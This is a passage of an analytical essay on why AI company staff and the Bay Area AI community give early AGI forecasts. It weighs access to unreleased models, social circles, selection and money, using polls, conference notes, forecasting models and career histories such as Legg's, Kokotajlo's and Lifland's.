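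Many of the community's arguments reach a wider audience through podcasts, above all Dwarkesh Patel's long interviews with researchers and executives. A reviewer in American Affairs called his interviews an oral history of the elite by someone open-minded, if not sympathetic, towards their project. Patel asks his guests more about trends and the future of humanity than about their careers. A student in London or Beijing can learn the community's reasoning from these interviews without knowing anybody in San Francisco, so location is a poor measure of who belongs to the community.

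Sun also interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each, including friends, acquaintances and strangers. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with roots in Effective Altruism, that when she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many workers within a few years, regardless of their politics or what they think will happen later.

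This is good evidence that company staff say in private roughly what their employers say in public. It is weaker evidence about timelines, because Sun asked about jobs and the future, and hasn't reported how many people she interviewed or what dates they gave. When she asked one AI engineer what AGI was, he said the question was impossible to answer and compared it to asking when aliens would land on Earth. Some people in the community apparently feel strongly that something huge is coming but have no forecast that anyone could check.

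### Recruitment and money

The fear of being left behind also affects where people work. A friend of Sun's, an AI doctoral student at Berkeley, said that about half the cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI labs and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get hired. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs. She attributes much of this movement to the belief that people without equity in a frontier company will soon have no economic power.

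If she is right, people hold the belief before they take the job, which is selection. Suppose a cohort of twenty students starts with ten who expect transformative AI soon and ten who don't. Seven of the believers and three of the doubters leave for the labs. Believers then make up 70% of those who left and 30% of those who stayed, although nobody has changed their mind. Selection barely affected the wider profession in the earlier example because the companies hired so few people. When they hire half of a cohort, the academics who remain are more sceptical as a group, and later surveys will find a wider gap between them and lab staff. However, "half the cohort" is one student's impression of one department.

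Companies encourage this sorting. Sun points out that in their early years the labs aimed their messages at investors and scarce technical talent, and that an executive who cared little about safety might pretend to care because the best researchers did. Funding has had a similar effect. According to Sun, who was reading Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind nearly ran out of money early on because venture capitalists wouldn't back scientists who talked about superintelligence and had no business plan. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, a San Francisco firm, invested largely because he thought AGI was possible.

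In a 2020 profile of OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review*, Karen Hao reported that employees' pay depended partly on how well they had absorbed the company's charter, which commits it to building AGI for everyone's benefit. A company that rewards commitment to that goal will probably attract few people who think AGI is far off, although an employee can accept the mission and still think AGI is thirty years away.

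### What doubt costs, inside and outside

If the community punishes dissent, its belief in short timelines should hold up better against contrary evidence than if it came from an information cascade. Sun calls "doomer" the lowest-status label a person can have in Silicon Valley. She told 80,000 Hours that this applies mainly to venture capitalists and start-ups, and less to the labs, where many so-called doomers work.

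The insult is aimed at people who want to slow AI down. Many of them are worried because they have very short timelines, so mocking them doesn't discourage early forecasts. "NPC" would better fit someone who expects AGI in 2060. The rewards for joining in are easier to see than the punishments for staying out, since Sun describes teasing and lost status but not people losing jobs or friends over a late forecast.

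Outside the community, social pressure favours scepticism. Sun says that journalists make fun of colleagues who believe in existential risk, and that the belief is also low-status among policy specialists. When she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. She sympathises with the scepticism, which she traces partly to reporters' experience of cryptocurrency, but thinks it has become a bias of its own. Academics and reporters therefore have social reasons to give late dates, just as engineers in San Francisco have social reasons to give early ones, so outsiders' forecasts are not a neutral baseline for judging those of AI company staff.

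### Is it a faith?

Several observers explain the community's beliefs as a kind of religion. Sun suggests that AGI is best understood in terms of faith, field-building and signals of membership. She also writes that all talk about AI, including the timelines, is "downstream of 50 people" in a mostly Bay Area subculture. The number is a figure of speech, and she doesn't trace any particular forecast to those people. She appeared on the Galaxy Brain podcast episode *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), and its show notes describe the boom as partly a matter of "quasi-religious devotion".

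Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argued in a 2024 paper that the pursuit of AGI grew out of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism and Effective Altruism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao describes belief in AGI as holding OpenAI together and justifying its demand for money and data.

These accounts may explain why particular people wanted to build AGI when few others took it seriously, but they are little evidence of whether a forecast date is right. The ideologies also change too slowly to explain forecasts that have moved by years within months. The investor Hunter Walk raised the first difficulty about Sun's essay on slang. In *It might not be true but it is real* (2025), he accepted that what she described was definitely real and asked whether it was also true.

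The belief is not universal in the technology industry either. In *The Majority AI View*, Dash (2025) wrote that most tech workers are thoughtful and cautious about AI, and that outsiders have an extremely distorted picture of their views. Dash is an industry veteran but offers no survey, so this is one well-connected person's impression, much like the impressions it contradicts. Dash's and Sun's impressions could both be accurate if Dash mostly knows engineers at ordinary software companies and Sun mostly knows people who build frontier models.

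### Anonymous polls of founders and investors

In November 2025, the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, which the journalist Eric Newcomer co-hosts in San Francisco, anonymously polled more than 300 attendees. *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* (Heath, 2025) reports that most were founders of AI companies, followed by investors, other people in the industry and journalists. Their most common prediction for when an independent committee of experts would declare AGI, under the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, was 2030.

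Alex Heath took the most popular answer, 2030, as a sign that the audience lacked faith in near-term progress. But 2030 is twelve years before the median for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' newest survey and twenty years before the LEAP experts' median for AGI. The question's wording may also have pushed the answers later, because respondents had to predict when a committee would act, and the companies had not yet named its members. Heath reports only the most popular answer, so the others may have been spread widely on either side of it.

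The poll also offers a small test of whether people hide their doubts. Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI* describes the bullish audience as "a bit more restrained when given anonymity", citing its median forecast that OpenAI's annualised revenue would grow from about $20 billion to $30 billion in 2026, which was less than some of AI's promoters expected. That shows some private caution about one company's sales. To show private caution about AGI, the organisers would have had to ask the same people the same question about it both on stage and anonymously.

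Heath also noticed that speakers hardly discussed AGI in 2025, although it had been a major theme of the first summit in 2023. They talked about customers and market share. At the November 2026 summit, 80% of those who answered a spot poll thought the AI industry was in a bubble, yet optimism about Anthropic's planned stock-market listing was nearly unanimous. Qasar Younis, who runs the software company Applied Intuition, urged the audience to leave San Francisco's echo chamber. Newcomer reports that he compared local venture capitalists to synthetic data (text a model generates to train other models), which can help but can also produce very odd results. Founders in San Francisco evidently feel free to criticise the city's enthusiasm, at least about money.

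### Two years at The Curve

People from the labs are more prominent at The Curve, an annual conference at Lighthaven, a group of houses in Berkeley converted into small meeting spaces. Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*, a book about how personalised media isolate people from opposing views, attended in 2025 and 2026 and published his notes each time.

In 2025 he found broad agreement that progress would accelerate, but much disagreement about how fast. Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve* gives one participant's summary of what people at the labs believe: current methods will keep improving smoothly, new methods will keep arriving, and the industry will overcome any shortage of computing power. Anyone who accepts all three claims will expect transformative AI soon. Scaling curves provide direct evidence about the first claim, but nobody can have measured methods that don't exist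 yet, and the third claim depends on factories and power stations as much as on laboratories.

A senior official said that models already wrote 90% of the code at one frontier lab. Someone else told Pariser that this gave a false impression, because the labs had automated fairly rigid, well-specified work and knew better than anyone how to adapt models to their own needs. On this view, staff see real progress, but they see it where AI is easiest to use, and so underestimate how hard other firms will find it to use.

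The organisers also put people who disagreed on the same stage. Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the argument that AI is a "normal technology" and will spread slowly, appeared with Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. They agreed that the size of coding task AI could complete alone might quadruple within a year, or double every six months. Progress since then has been a little faster. They disagreed about whether AI would soon improve itself with little human help, which Kapoor's side considered a long way off, if it ever happens. Their dispute was about what would happen after the next year or so, and neither had results from that period to cite.

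Elsewhere at the conference, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the source of the 2.5-month estimate, debated the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who argued that intelligence alone would not let an AI take over a chaotic world in which other AIs were on guard. Debates like these are the community's best reply to the charge of groupthink. Members invite critics to make strong objections in person, and often still don't agree. But this is only a partial reply, because many of the arguments were about how dangerous or disruptive AI would be, and people can disagree strongly about that while all expecting transformative AI soon.

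In 2025, participants generally thought that systems able to develop better versions of themselves might be a few years away or much further. By 2026, the range of dates had narrowed. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a panel that opened with a scenario in which AI agents run most experiments by the middle of 2027 and set the research agenda by the end of that year. Most people he spoke with seemed to accept this, and thought the cycle of self-improvement would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed.

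LEAP's panel also saw a year of new models, but its average forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The two groups answered different questions, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Still, attendees seem to have changed their views much more. They may have heard more from inside the companies, or they may have amplified one another's alarm. People who expect transformative AI later may also have stayed away. Pariser warns that he saw only a small part of the event and that his own interests shaped what he noticed.

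Not all attendees accepted the earliest dates. Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington and once sat on OpenAI's board, described a "minimum viable superintelligence" that could work alone for long periods and learn continuously. She expected it soon, perhaps in five to ten years, and remarked that long timelines "aren't what they used to be".

Pariser mentions a letter in which more than 1,300 employees and leaders at the top labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that such calls come from the people with the clearest view of AI's progress and the strongest incentives to keep racing. Staff who own shares in their employer have little to gain from asking governments to slow it down, so the letter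 is evidence that they are sincere. It can't show whether their beliefs come from what they have seen or from the people they know.

### The AI Futures Project

The best-known group with short timelines and no inside access to the companies is Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, a non-profit in Berkeley. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, but his group now has to build its forecasts from published measurements, surveys and conversations. It explains its reasoning in enough detail that readers can see how much of it depends on evidence from inside the companies.

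One of its methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group assumes that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals, and estimates when the uplift will be large enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. In summer 2026 Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold uplift of 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, until spring 2028.

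The result depends heavily on today's uplift from AI, which outsiders can't observe directly. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic staff gave answers that averaged 4x. METR had found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, but its study probably understated the effect because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

| Source of the estimate | Current uplift | Doubling time of the extra speed | Uplift reaches 20 |
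|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | 4 | 3.5 months | Early 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | 2 | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| Bottom of METR's range | 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The same formula gives dates three years apart, depending on whose measurement is used. Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, and chose a figure below theirs but well above METR's. He also lengthened his doubling time out of deference to his colleague Eli Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. That is sensible, but his forecast now partly reflects theirs, so averaging the three forecasts would count some opinions twice.

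Two other methods, based on revenue and on time horizons, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date as the uplift method, and he took their agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its views, although it tried to pick them before looking at the results. If the errors of the three methods have a correlation of 0.8, then under Clemen and Winkler's formula the three together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent methods.

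The AI Futures Project shows that people can expect drastic change before 2030 without working at a frontier company. The companies' private evidence may still matter, though, because some of it reached the group through surveys and friends.

### Four groups compared

Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is the most prominent example of someone who has full access to a company's unreleased models but works outside San Francisco, in his case in London. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which also builds large language models, lives in Britain. He said at a London summit in June 2026 that we have probably reached AGI already, according to Newcomer's *CVAI London*. That is earlier than forecasts from San Francisco, but he seems to be using a very weak definition of AGI.

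Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral in Paris, is a counterexample. In April 2024 he told *The New York Times* that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away but would arrive within our lifetimes. Sun spent two weeks in China talking to people in the AI industry and found much the same sense of inevitability as in San Francisco, but she did not report any timelines.

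The UK's AI Security Institute also has access to some models before release, because companies let it test them. It publishes measurements but no official date for AGI, so it isn't in the table. Most of the other entries come from leaders, because few ordinary staff have made dated forecasts in public.

| | Access to unreleased models | No company access |
|---|---|---|
| In the Bay Area community | Amodei, Anthropic: powerful AI could be two years away (January 2026) | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project: even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (summer 2026). Cerebral Valley audience: experts declare AGI in 2030, the most popular answer (November 2025) |
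| Elsewhere | Hassabis, London: AGI in 2028 or 2029 (October 2026). Liang, China: two, five or ten years (July 2024). Mensch, Paris: doesn't believe in AGI (April 2024) | LEAP experts: 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 (spring 2026). Toner, Washington: superintelligence in perhaps five to ten years (October 2026) |

Neither access nor the community explains the whole gap alone, because Kokotajlo and the founders, who are in the community but lack access, and Hassabis, who has access but is outside the community, all give dates close to Amodei's. The founders' most popular date was twenty years before the median of LEAP's experts, and Hassabis's is about 21 years before it. Amodei, who has both influences, gives a date only a year or two earlier than people with one. If each influence had separately shortened timelines by about twenty years, people with both would expect AGI about forty years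 before LEAP's experts do, or around 2009.

Either influence may be enough by itself, with the second adding little. A simpler explanation is that something else, such as an early interest in AGI or a habit of following AI closely, produces short timelines in both groups and also leads people to found AI companies, join them or move to Berkeley. That would be selection, or unequal attention to public evidence. The table cannot show which explanation is right because its definitions vary too much. Kokotajlo's superhuman researcher is a much narrower target than LEAP's AGI.

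The comparison also depends on when each statement was made. In January 2026, when Amodei made the forecast in the table, Hassabis's range still ran from 2030 to 2035. The forecast from London was then two to seven years later than the one from San Francisco, as the community explanation predicts. By October 2026 the difference had shrunk to about a year. New models or his rivals could have persuaded Hassabis, so a comparison made in either month alone would make the evidence look clearer than it is.

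### Why the comparison is imperfect

Hassabis and his colleagues are poor examples of people who formed their views far from the community. Sun notes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped to popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, before any frontier company existed. By the end of 2011 Legg was predicting human-level AI by about 2028, and in 2023 he gave even odds for the same year. He can't have based the 2011 forecast on the large language models that staff now cite as evidence. A company whose founders held such a belief, and whose early funding came partly from an investor who shared it, will tend to hire people who find it plausible, wherever its offices are.

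The AI Security Institute recruits from the same circles. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the institute's staff turned out to have short timelines, their access, their former colleagues and their reasons for applying could all help explain why.

Berkeley has the reverse problem, because information leaks into it. Attendees at The Curve mostly spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear without naming the speaker. After hearing a rival lab's plan for keeping AI under control, a friend of Pariser's who works at a major lab told him it was basically the same as their own company's. If employees of competing labs can compare plans at a weekend conference, non-profit researchers there can learn a good deal too. Noah Smith, who sees the scene as an urban economist's dream, stresses that people who live near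 others in their industry exchange tacit knowledge as well as job offers.

People's views on AI affect whether they join the community in the first place. *Survey of AI safety leaders* asked attendees at a summit on existential security for their AGI timelines. One reader commented that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Those who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The same selection probably affects who works at the non-profits around Berkeley.

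For a fairer comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all employ people in both London and the Bay Area, could ask staff with the same job and the same access in each place for their forecasts. Chinese developers would be another useful test. Liang said in 2024 that the team behind one of DeepSeek's main models included nobody who had returned from overseas, so its engineers would be much less likely than Londoners to have former flatmates at Anthropic. But they do read the same papers and can listen to the same podcasts.

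## Career histories: beliefs before joining, after leaving, and with money at stake

Comparing cities is difficult because people choose where they live and whom they work with. Following one person through several jobs avoids part of this problem, because their temperament stays roughly the same while their access to unreleased models changes. Several well-known insiders made dated forecasts before, during or after their time at a frontier company. Some of them already expected human-level AI to arrive early when no company yet had a powerful model to show them.

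### Legg's forecast before DeepMind

In December 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg was a researcher at University College London. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a yearly review of his predictions, Legg (2009) wrote that for the past ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. This time he tried to be more exact, giving 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average, and a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036. The average was later than 2025 because he thought AGI might not arrive until the 2030s.

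His evidence was public. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers over fifty years and expected them to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, so the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Neuroscience encouraged him, because the brain seemed to use a kind of reinforcement learning that computer scientists already understood. He guessed that within ten years new learning methods would be good enough to do the job of the cortex, which he thought was the hardest part of the brain to reproduce.

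In the comments, Carl Shulman asked whether equally clever people with the same knowledge would give similar dates. If not, he wrote, Legg needed to explain why before putting 90% on an eighteen-year window. He pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that he knew few people who followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, but he admitted that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked and in who studied these subjects at all. He hoped Tenenbaum was right, but thought cognitive science was unlikely to help anyone build AGI.

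That exchange had much in common with today's dispute, although no unreleased models or company shares were involved. A few people who knew one another agreed on an early date and had reasons to discount experts in neighbouring fields. Legg also wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers because they feared other academics would think them cranks. Anyone judging expert opinion from published papers in 2009 would have missed them.

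Legg then spent thirteen years inside DeepMind, and his forecast hardly changed. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI*. Even if he had learned nothing, his forecast would normally have moved somewhat later, because years had passed without AGI. Legg described his forecast as log-normal, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. If such a curve starts in 2010, peaks in 2025 and has an average of 2028, its median is about 2027, and almost 30% of the probability falls before the end of 2023. Ruling out those years moves the median to about 2029.

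Someone who had learned nothing since 2009 except that AGI had not arrived would therefore have said 2029, while Legg said 2028. Access to one of the world's best AI laboratories seems to have moved his estimate by about a year. DeepMind's results may have matched what he already expected, which would be to his credit, or he may have become attached to a date he had repeated for more than twenty years.

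### The staff vote at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees used to vote every year on when AGI would arrive. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that half the lab expected it within fifteen years, or by about 2035. In the nearest AI Impacts survey, from 2016, researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2061. The definitions differ, but this gap of about 26 years was wider than the gap of about fifteen years between Amodei's forecast and the newest survey median.

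OpenAI staff had some private evidence for their optimism, but no remarkable secret model. Their best public system was GPT-2, which could write a convincing paragraph but soon became incoherent, and the company did not announce GPT-3 until May 2020, three months after Hao's article. The evidence came from OpenAI researchers' measurements of how language models improve with size, and they published the first of these scaling laws in January 2020. A few employees had therefore seen the curves before other people, but anyone who used them to predict a date for AGI had to add a lot of their own judgment.

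The vote therefore suggests that OpenAI attracted people with short timelines before access could have shortened them much. But Hao wrote that the estimates differed widely, and the other half of the lab expected to wait more than fifteen years or did not expect AGI at all, although the company's charter committed them to building it. She also described the vote as mostly a fun way to bond, so nobody had a strong reason to be accurate. Still, such a wide spread is hard to reconcile with staff simply copying their leaders.

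### Kokotajlo before, during and after OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo has left the most complete record. He worked at AI Impacts and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London non-profit, before he joined OpenAI in 2022. He resigned in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median dates for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

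| Date of forecast | Median | His situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Outside the frontier companies |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Outside the frontier companies |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Outside the frontier companies |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| December 2022 | 2027 | OpenAI |
| January 2025 | 2027 | AI Futures Project, after leaving OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AI Futures Project |
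| November 2025 | 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | AI Futures Project |

The early entries are rough. The group worked out the 2070 and 2050 medians from the 30% and then 40% chances he gave for 2040. The November 2020 entry is his date for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. Even so, about 41 years of the 43-year drop in his median came before he worked at a frontier company. The group gives no reason for the twenty-year drop during 2020, but OpenAI announced GPT-3 in a public paper in the middle of that year.

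Kokotajlo attributed little of his view to his time at OpenAI. He wrote that his timelines were already fairly short when he joined in early 2022 and that events had gone mostly as he expected. Still, the change from 2029 to 2027 was substantial in one sense, because it cut his expected wait from about six and a half years to four and a half. The timing of the change is also unclear, because the group says in one place that he joined early in 2022 and in another that he joined late that year. If he joined early, he was probably at OpenAI when GPT-4 finished training. If he joined late, he changed his mind around the time that ChatGPT gave people outside OpenAI a reason to do the same.

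His views before OpenAI were also unusually detailed. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, building each on the one before. He imagined that in 2023 almost half of the AI risk community, to which he belonged, would come to expect a point of no return by 2030. He attributed this partly to arguments "percolating around" and partly to the uncanny experience of talking to chatbots. He did not work at a lab when he wrote this.

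Kokotajlo did have contacts at the labs, however. He later recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the scenario seemed about right, and less wild to them than to everyone else. His history is good evidence that a person can reach short timelines without a company's private data, but it does much less to rule out the influence of friends.

His forecast moved later after he left. In February 2025 he moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing from benchmark results, though he added that a slowdown in pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions. In August he gave the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared. By November he was saying 2030, because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario he had published that spring. His circle therefore did not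 only push its members towards earlier dates, since a colleague helped develop the argument behind the February change. By summer 2026 he was giving earlier dates again.

Revising his forecast in public led to misleading press coverage. *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with colleagues in April 2025, used 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, though his median was 2028. When the group published a new forecasting model, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median, which exaggerated the change. One headline said that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the destruction of humanity. A forecaster who fears such headlines may prefer to leave an old date unchanged.

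### A forecaster who never had access

Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, is a useful comparison because he shortened his timeline without working at a frontier company. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was 2060. He discounted the views he heard because he assumed that people in AI and AI safety tend towards short timelines, or get involved because they already have them. By July 2022 his median was 2050, after models had improved much faster than he expected on MATH and MMLU, which test competition mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 it was 2038.

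Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo, the employee, shortened his median by two years, from 2029 to 2027, while Lifland, the outsider, shortened his by 22. Lifland's median started much later, so he had far more room to shorten it, but public evidence was clearly enough to produce a very large change.

In mid-2024 Lifland moved his forecast again, from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly due to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". This is the most candid statement of social influence in any of these histories. By his own account, the people around him may explain some of the last three years of a 25-year shift. The real share could be larger, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them, or smaller, because those people may have given him good arguments that he has since forgotten.

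His median reached 2031 in April 2025, then moved to 2035 by the end of the year as he corrected his group's model. He had not left his circle either. None of the people in these histories joined a frontier company expecting transformative AI to arrive late and then abandoned that view after seeing internal results, which would be the clearest evidence for the access explanation. The o1 researchers' accounts of changing their minds come closest, but they were about a method, not a date.

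### What former insiders forecast

Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy all left OpenAI in the first half of 2024, but their forecasts differ a good deal. If access to inside information determined a person's timeline, they should give similar dates.

Aschenbrenner expected AGI as soon as 2027 when he published his essay that June. He wrote in it that, although he had worked at OpenAI, he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. If that is true, inside evidence was not essential to his case. But a former employee bound by confidentiality could hardly have said otherwise, so such accounts of what persuaded people are less informative than they seem.

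Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and probably saw more than the other three. In 2023 he told three board members that Sam Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises Karen Hao's reporting. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI able to learn as people do, and then surpass them, was five to twenty years away. He thought people still generalised from experience much better than models, and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research.

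Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who returned to it for a year in 2023, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He based this on the failings of publicly available agents, such as their inability to keep learning, and on his long experience of watching AI demonstrations take years to become dependable products. He described his timeline as five to ten times longer than those heard at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of the sceptics.

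Yann LeCun disagreed with the short forecasts while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He argued for years that larger language models would not lead to human-level AI, because they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. In October 2024 he said human-level AI might be ten years away. The community explanation can account for his view fairly easily, because he worked mainly in New York. So can the access explanation, because he led long-term research while another team at Meta built its main language models.

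| Person | Frontier company | Forecast | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, until 2024 | AGI as soon as 2027 (June 2024) | Public trends and his own analysis |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2022–2024 | AGI around 2030 (November 2025) | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| Sutskever | OpenAI, until 2024 | Human-like learning in 2030–2045 (November 2025) | Models generalise poorly |
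| Karpathy | OpenAI, 2015–2017 and 2023–2024 | AGI around 2035 (October 2025) | Limits of current agents |
| LeCun | Meta, until 2025 | Human-level AI perhaps around 2034 (October 2024) | Language models lack key abilities |

In the autumn of 2025, three former OpenAI employees gave forecasts ranging from 2030 to as late as 2045, a wide spread for people who had recently seen the same company from the inside. OpenAI staff also disagreed while they still worked there. When *The New York Times* quoted Altman in 2023 as expecting a very slow takeoff, meaning a gradual move from human-level AI to something far beyond it, Kokotajlo wrote that many people at OpenAI were mistaken about this.

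All five dates are still earlier than 2050, the median LEAP's experts gave for their stricter definition. Even LeCun, whom journalists often call the industry's leading sceptic, spoke of about a decade. So part of the gap between insiders and academics remains even among the insiders who complain most about short timelines.

### Who gains from an early date

Company leaders have a financial reason to prefer early dates for transformative AI. Brian Merchant argued in AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) that OpenAI started without a business model in mind and directed investors and the public to its pursuit of AGI instead. In his account, companies told a story about a technology so powerful that its owners could ask it how to make money. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent about $9 billion, so it depended on investors who expected it to grow much larger.

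The date matters to such investors because they value distant profits less than near ones. Suppose they think a company will be worth $5 trillion on the day it builds AGI, and they want a return of 20% a year. The company is worth about $2.9 trillion today if AGI is three years away, about $800 billion if it is ten years away, and about $130 billion if it is twenty years away. An executive who persuades investors to expect AGI in three years instead of ten more than triples the company's value.

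Ordinary employees also gain when the company's value rises, but they can do little to raise it. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion, and a public forecast raises that by 0.1%, or $500 million. A founder with a 2% stake gains $10 million. An engineer with shares worth $2 million gains $2,000, and her forecast is far less likely to move the price. She has little reason to lie about her timeline, especially in a private vote or an anonymous survey. Money therefore explains executives' public statements much better than what staff tell their friends.

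Money can still affect what staff believe without anyone lying. Managers give time and computing power to projects that look promising and move people off those that don't. Employees see failures too, but they are surrounded by projects that someone expected to succeed. An engineer who has bet her career and savings on a company also has a strong incentive to find the arguments for its success convincing. Kokotajlo has written that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think they are immune, and that he struggled with this at OpenAI. He was describing how hard it is to say that AI might kill everyone, though, and the pressure to predict AGI soon may be much weaker.

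Financial incentives don't always favour early dates either. An employee's shares could lose their value if a rival built AGI first, or if a government took control of the technology. Sutskever raised $3 billion for Safe Superintelligence, a company that described superintelligence on its website as within reach, and then told an interviewer it might take twenty years. One could reply that a period when progress depends more on research than on computing power suits a founder who has less computing power than his rivals, but it is easy to find a financial motive for almost any forecast.

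### Giving up money and asking for delay

People who act against their financial interest give better evidence of what they believe than people who only speak. 80,000 Hours reported that when Kokotajlo resigned, he risked losing millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. The encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts the amount at about $2 million and reports that by May 2024 he had confirmed that he kept his vested shares. He could not have counted on keeping them when he refused.

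The episode shows how much he valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI, and it makes it implausible that he held his views purely for money. It is weaker evidence about his timeline, since a person might do the same to warn of a danger twenty years away. His later forecasts are a more direct test of the money explanation. He still owned the shares, and his reputation rested on *AI 2027*, which had about a million visitors to its page in the first few weeks, yet he then moved his forecast date later.

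In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks without reprisal and arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. By 2026 some staff wanted more than protection for speaking out, and more than 1,300 employees and leaders signed the letter about pacing AI development.

Signers of that letter gave up much less than people who refused OpenAI's agreement. A single signature was unlikely to slow anything down. The letter also asked for coordinated measures, which would restrain rivals too, and companies already in the lead can do well when everyone has to slow down. The signers' company leaders were saying similar things in public. The letter is still hard to explain as salesmanship, but the thousands who did not sign may have disagreed with it, worried about their jobs or never read it.

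Jacob Coxon went further than the signers when he resigned in September 2026. He had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had probably seen scaling curves from two rival companies. Very few people have, so his alarm deserves weight. But his complaint that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes implies that colleagues with similar access were calmer than he was. Reporters seek out people who resign in alarm and pay no attention to engineers who leave because they have concluded that progress is slowing.

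### Shares and savings

Staff might reveal their beliefs more honestly through what they do with their own money than through what they say. In October 2025, according to press reports at the time, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of the roughly $10.3 billion in shares the company would have let them sell. Some people took the unsold shares as a sign of confidence. Others could as easily have asked why anyone who expected AGI within three years was selling at all.

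Neither reading is safe, because a sensible believer would still sell some shares. Suppose an engineer has all her wealth in company stock. She sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive soon and multiply the stock's value by ten, and a 50% chance that the stock will lose 80% of its value. If she cares equally about each doubling of her wealth, she should keep about 57% of her shares. A colleague who puts the chance of AGI at 20%, and otherwise agrees with her, should keep only about 16%. Beliefs therefore affect sales, but so do taxes, mortgages and aversion to risk. The total sold is weak evidence of what staff believe unless we also know how much each person held. The value of the shares also depends on the company's own success, and an employee might expect another company to build AGI soon.

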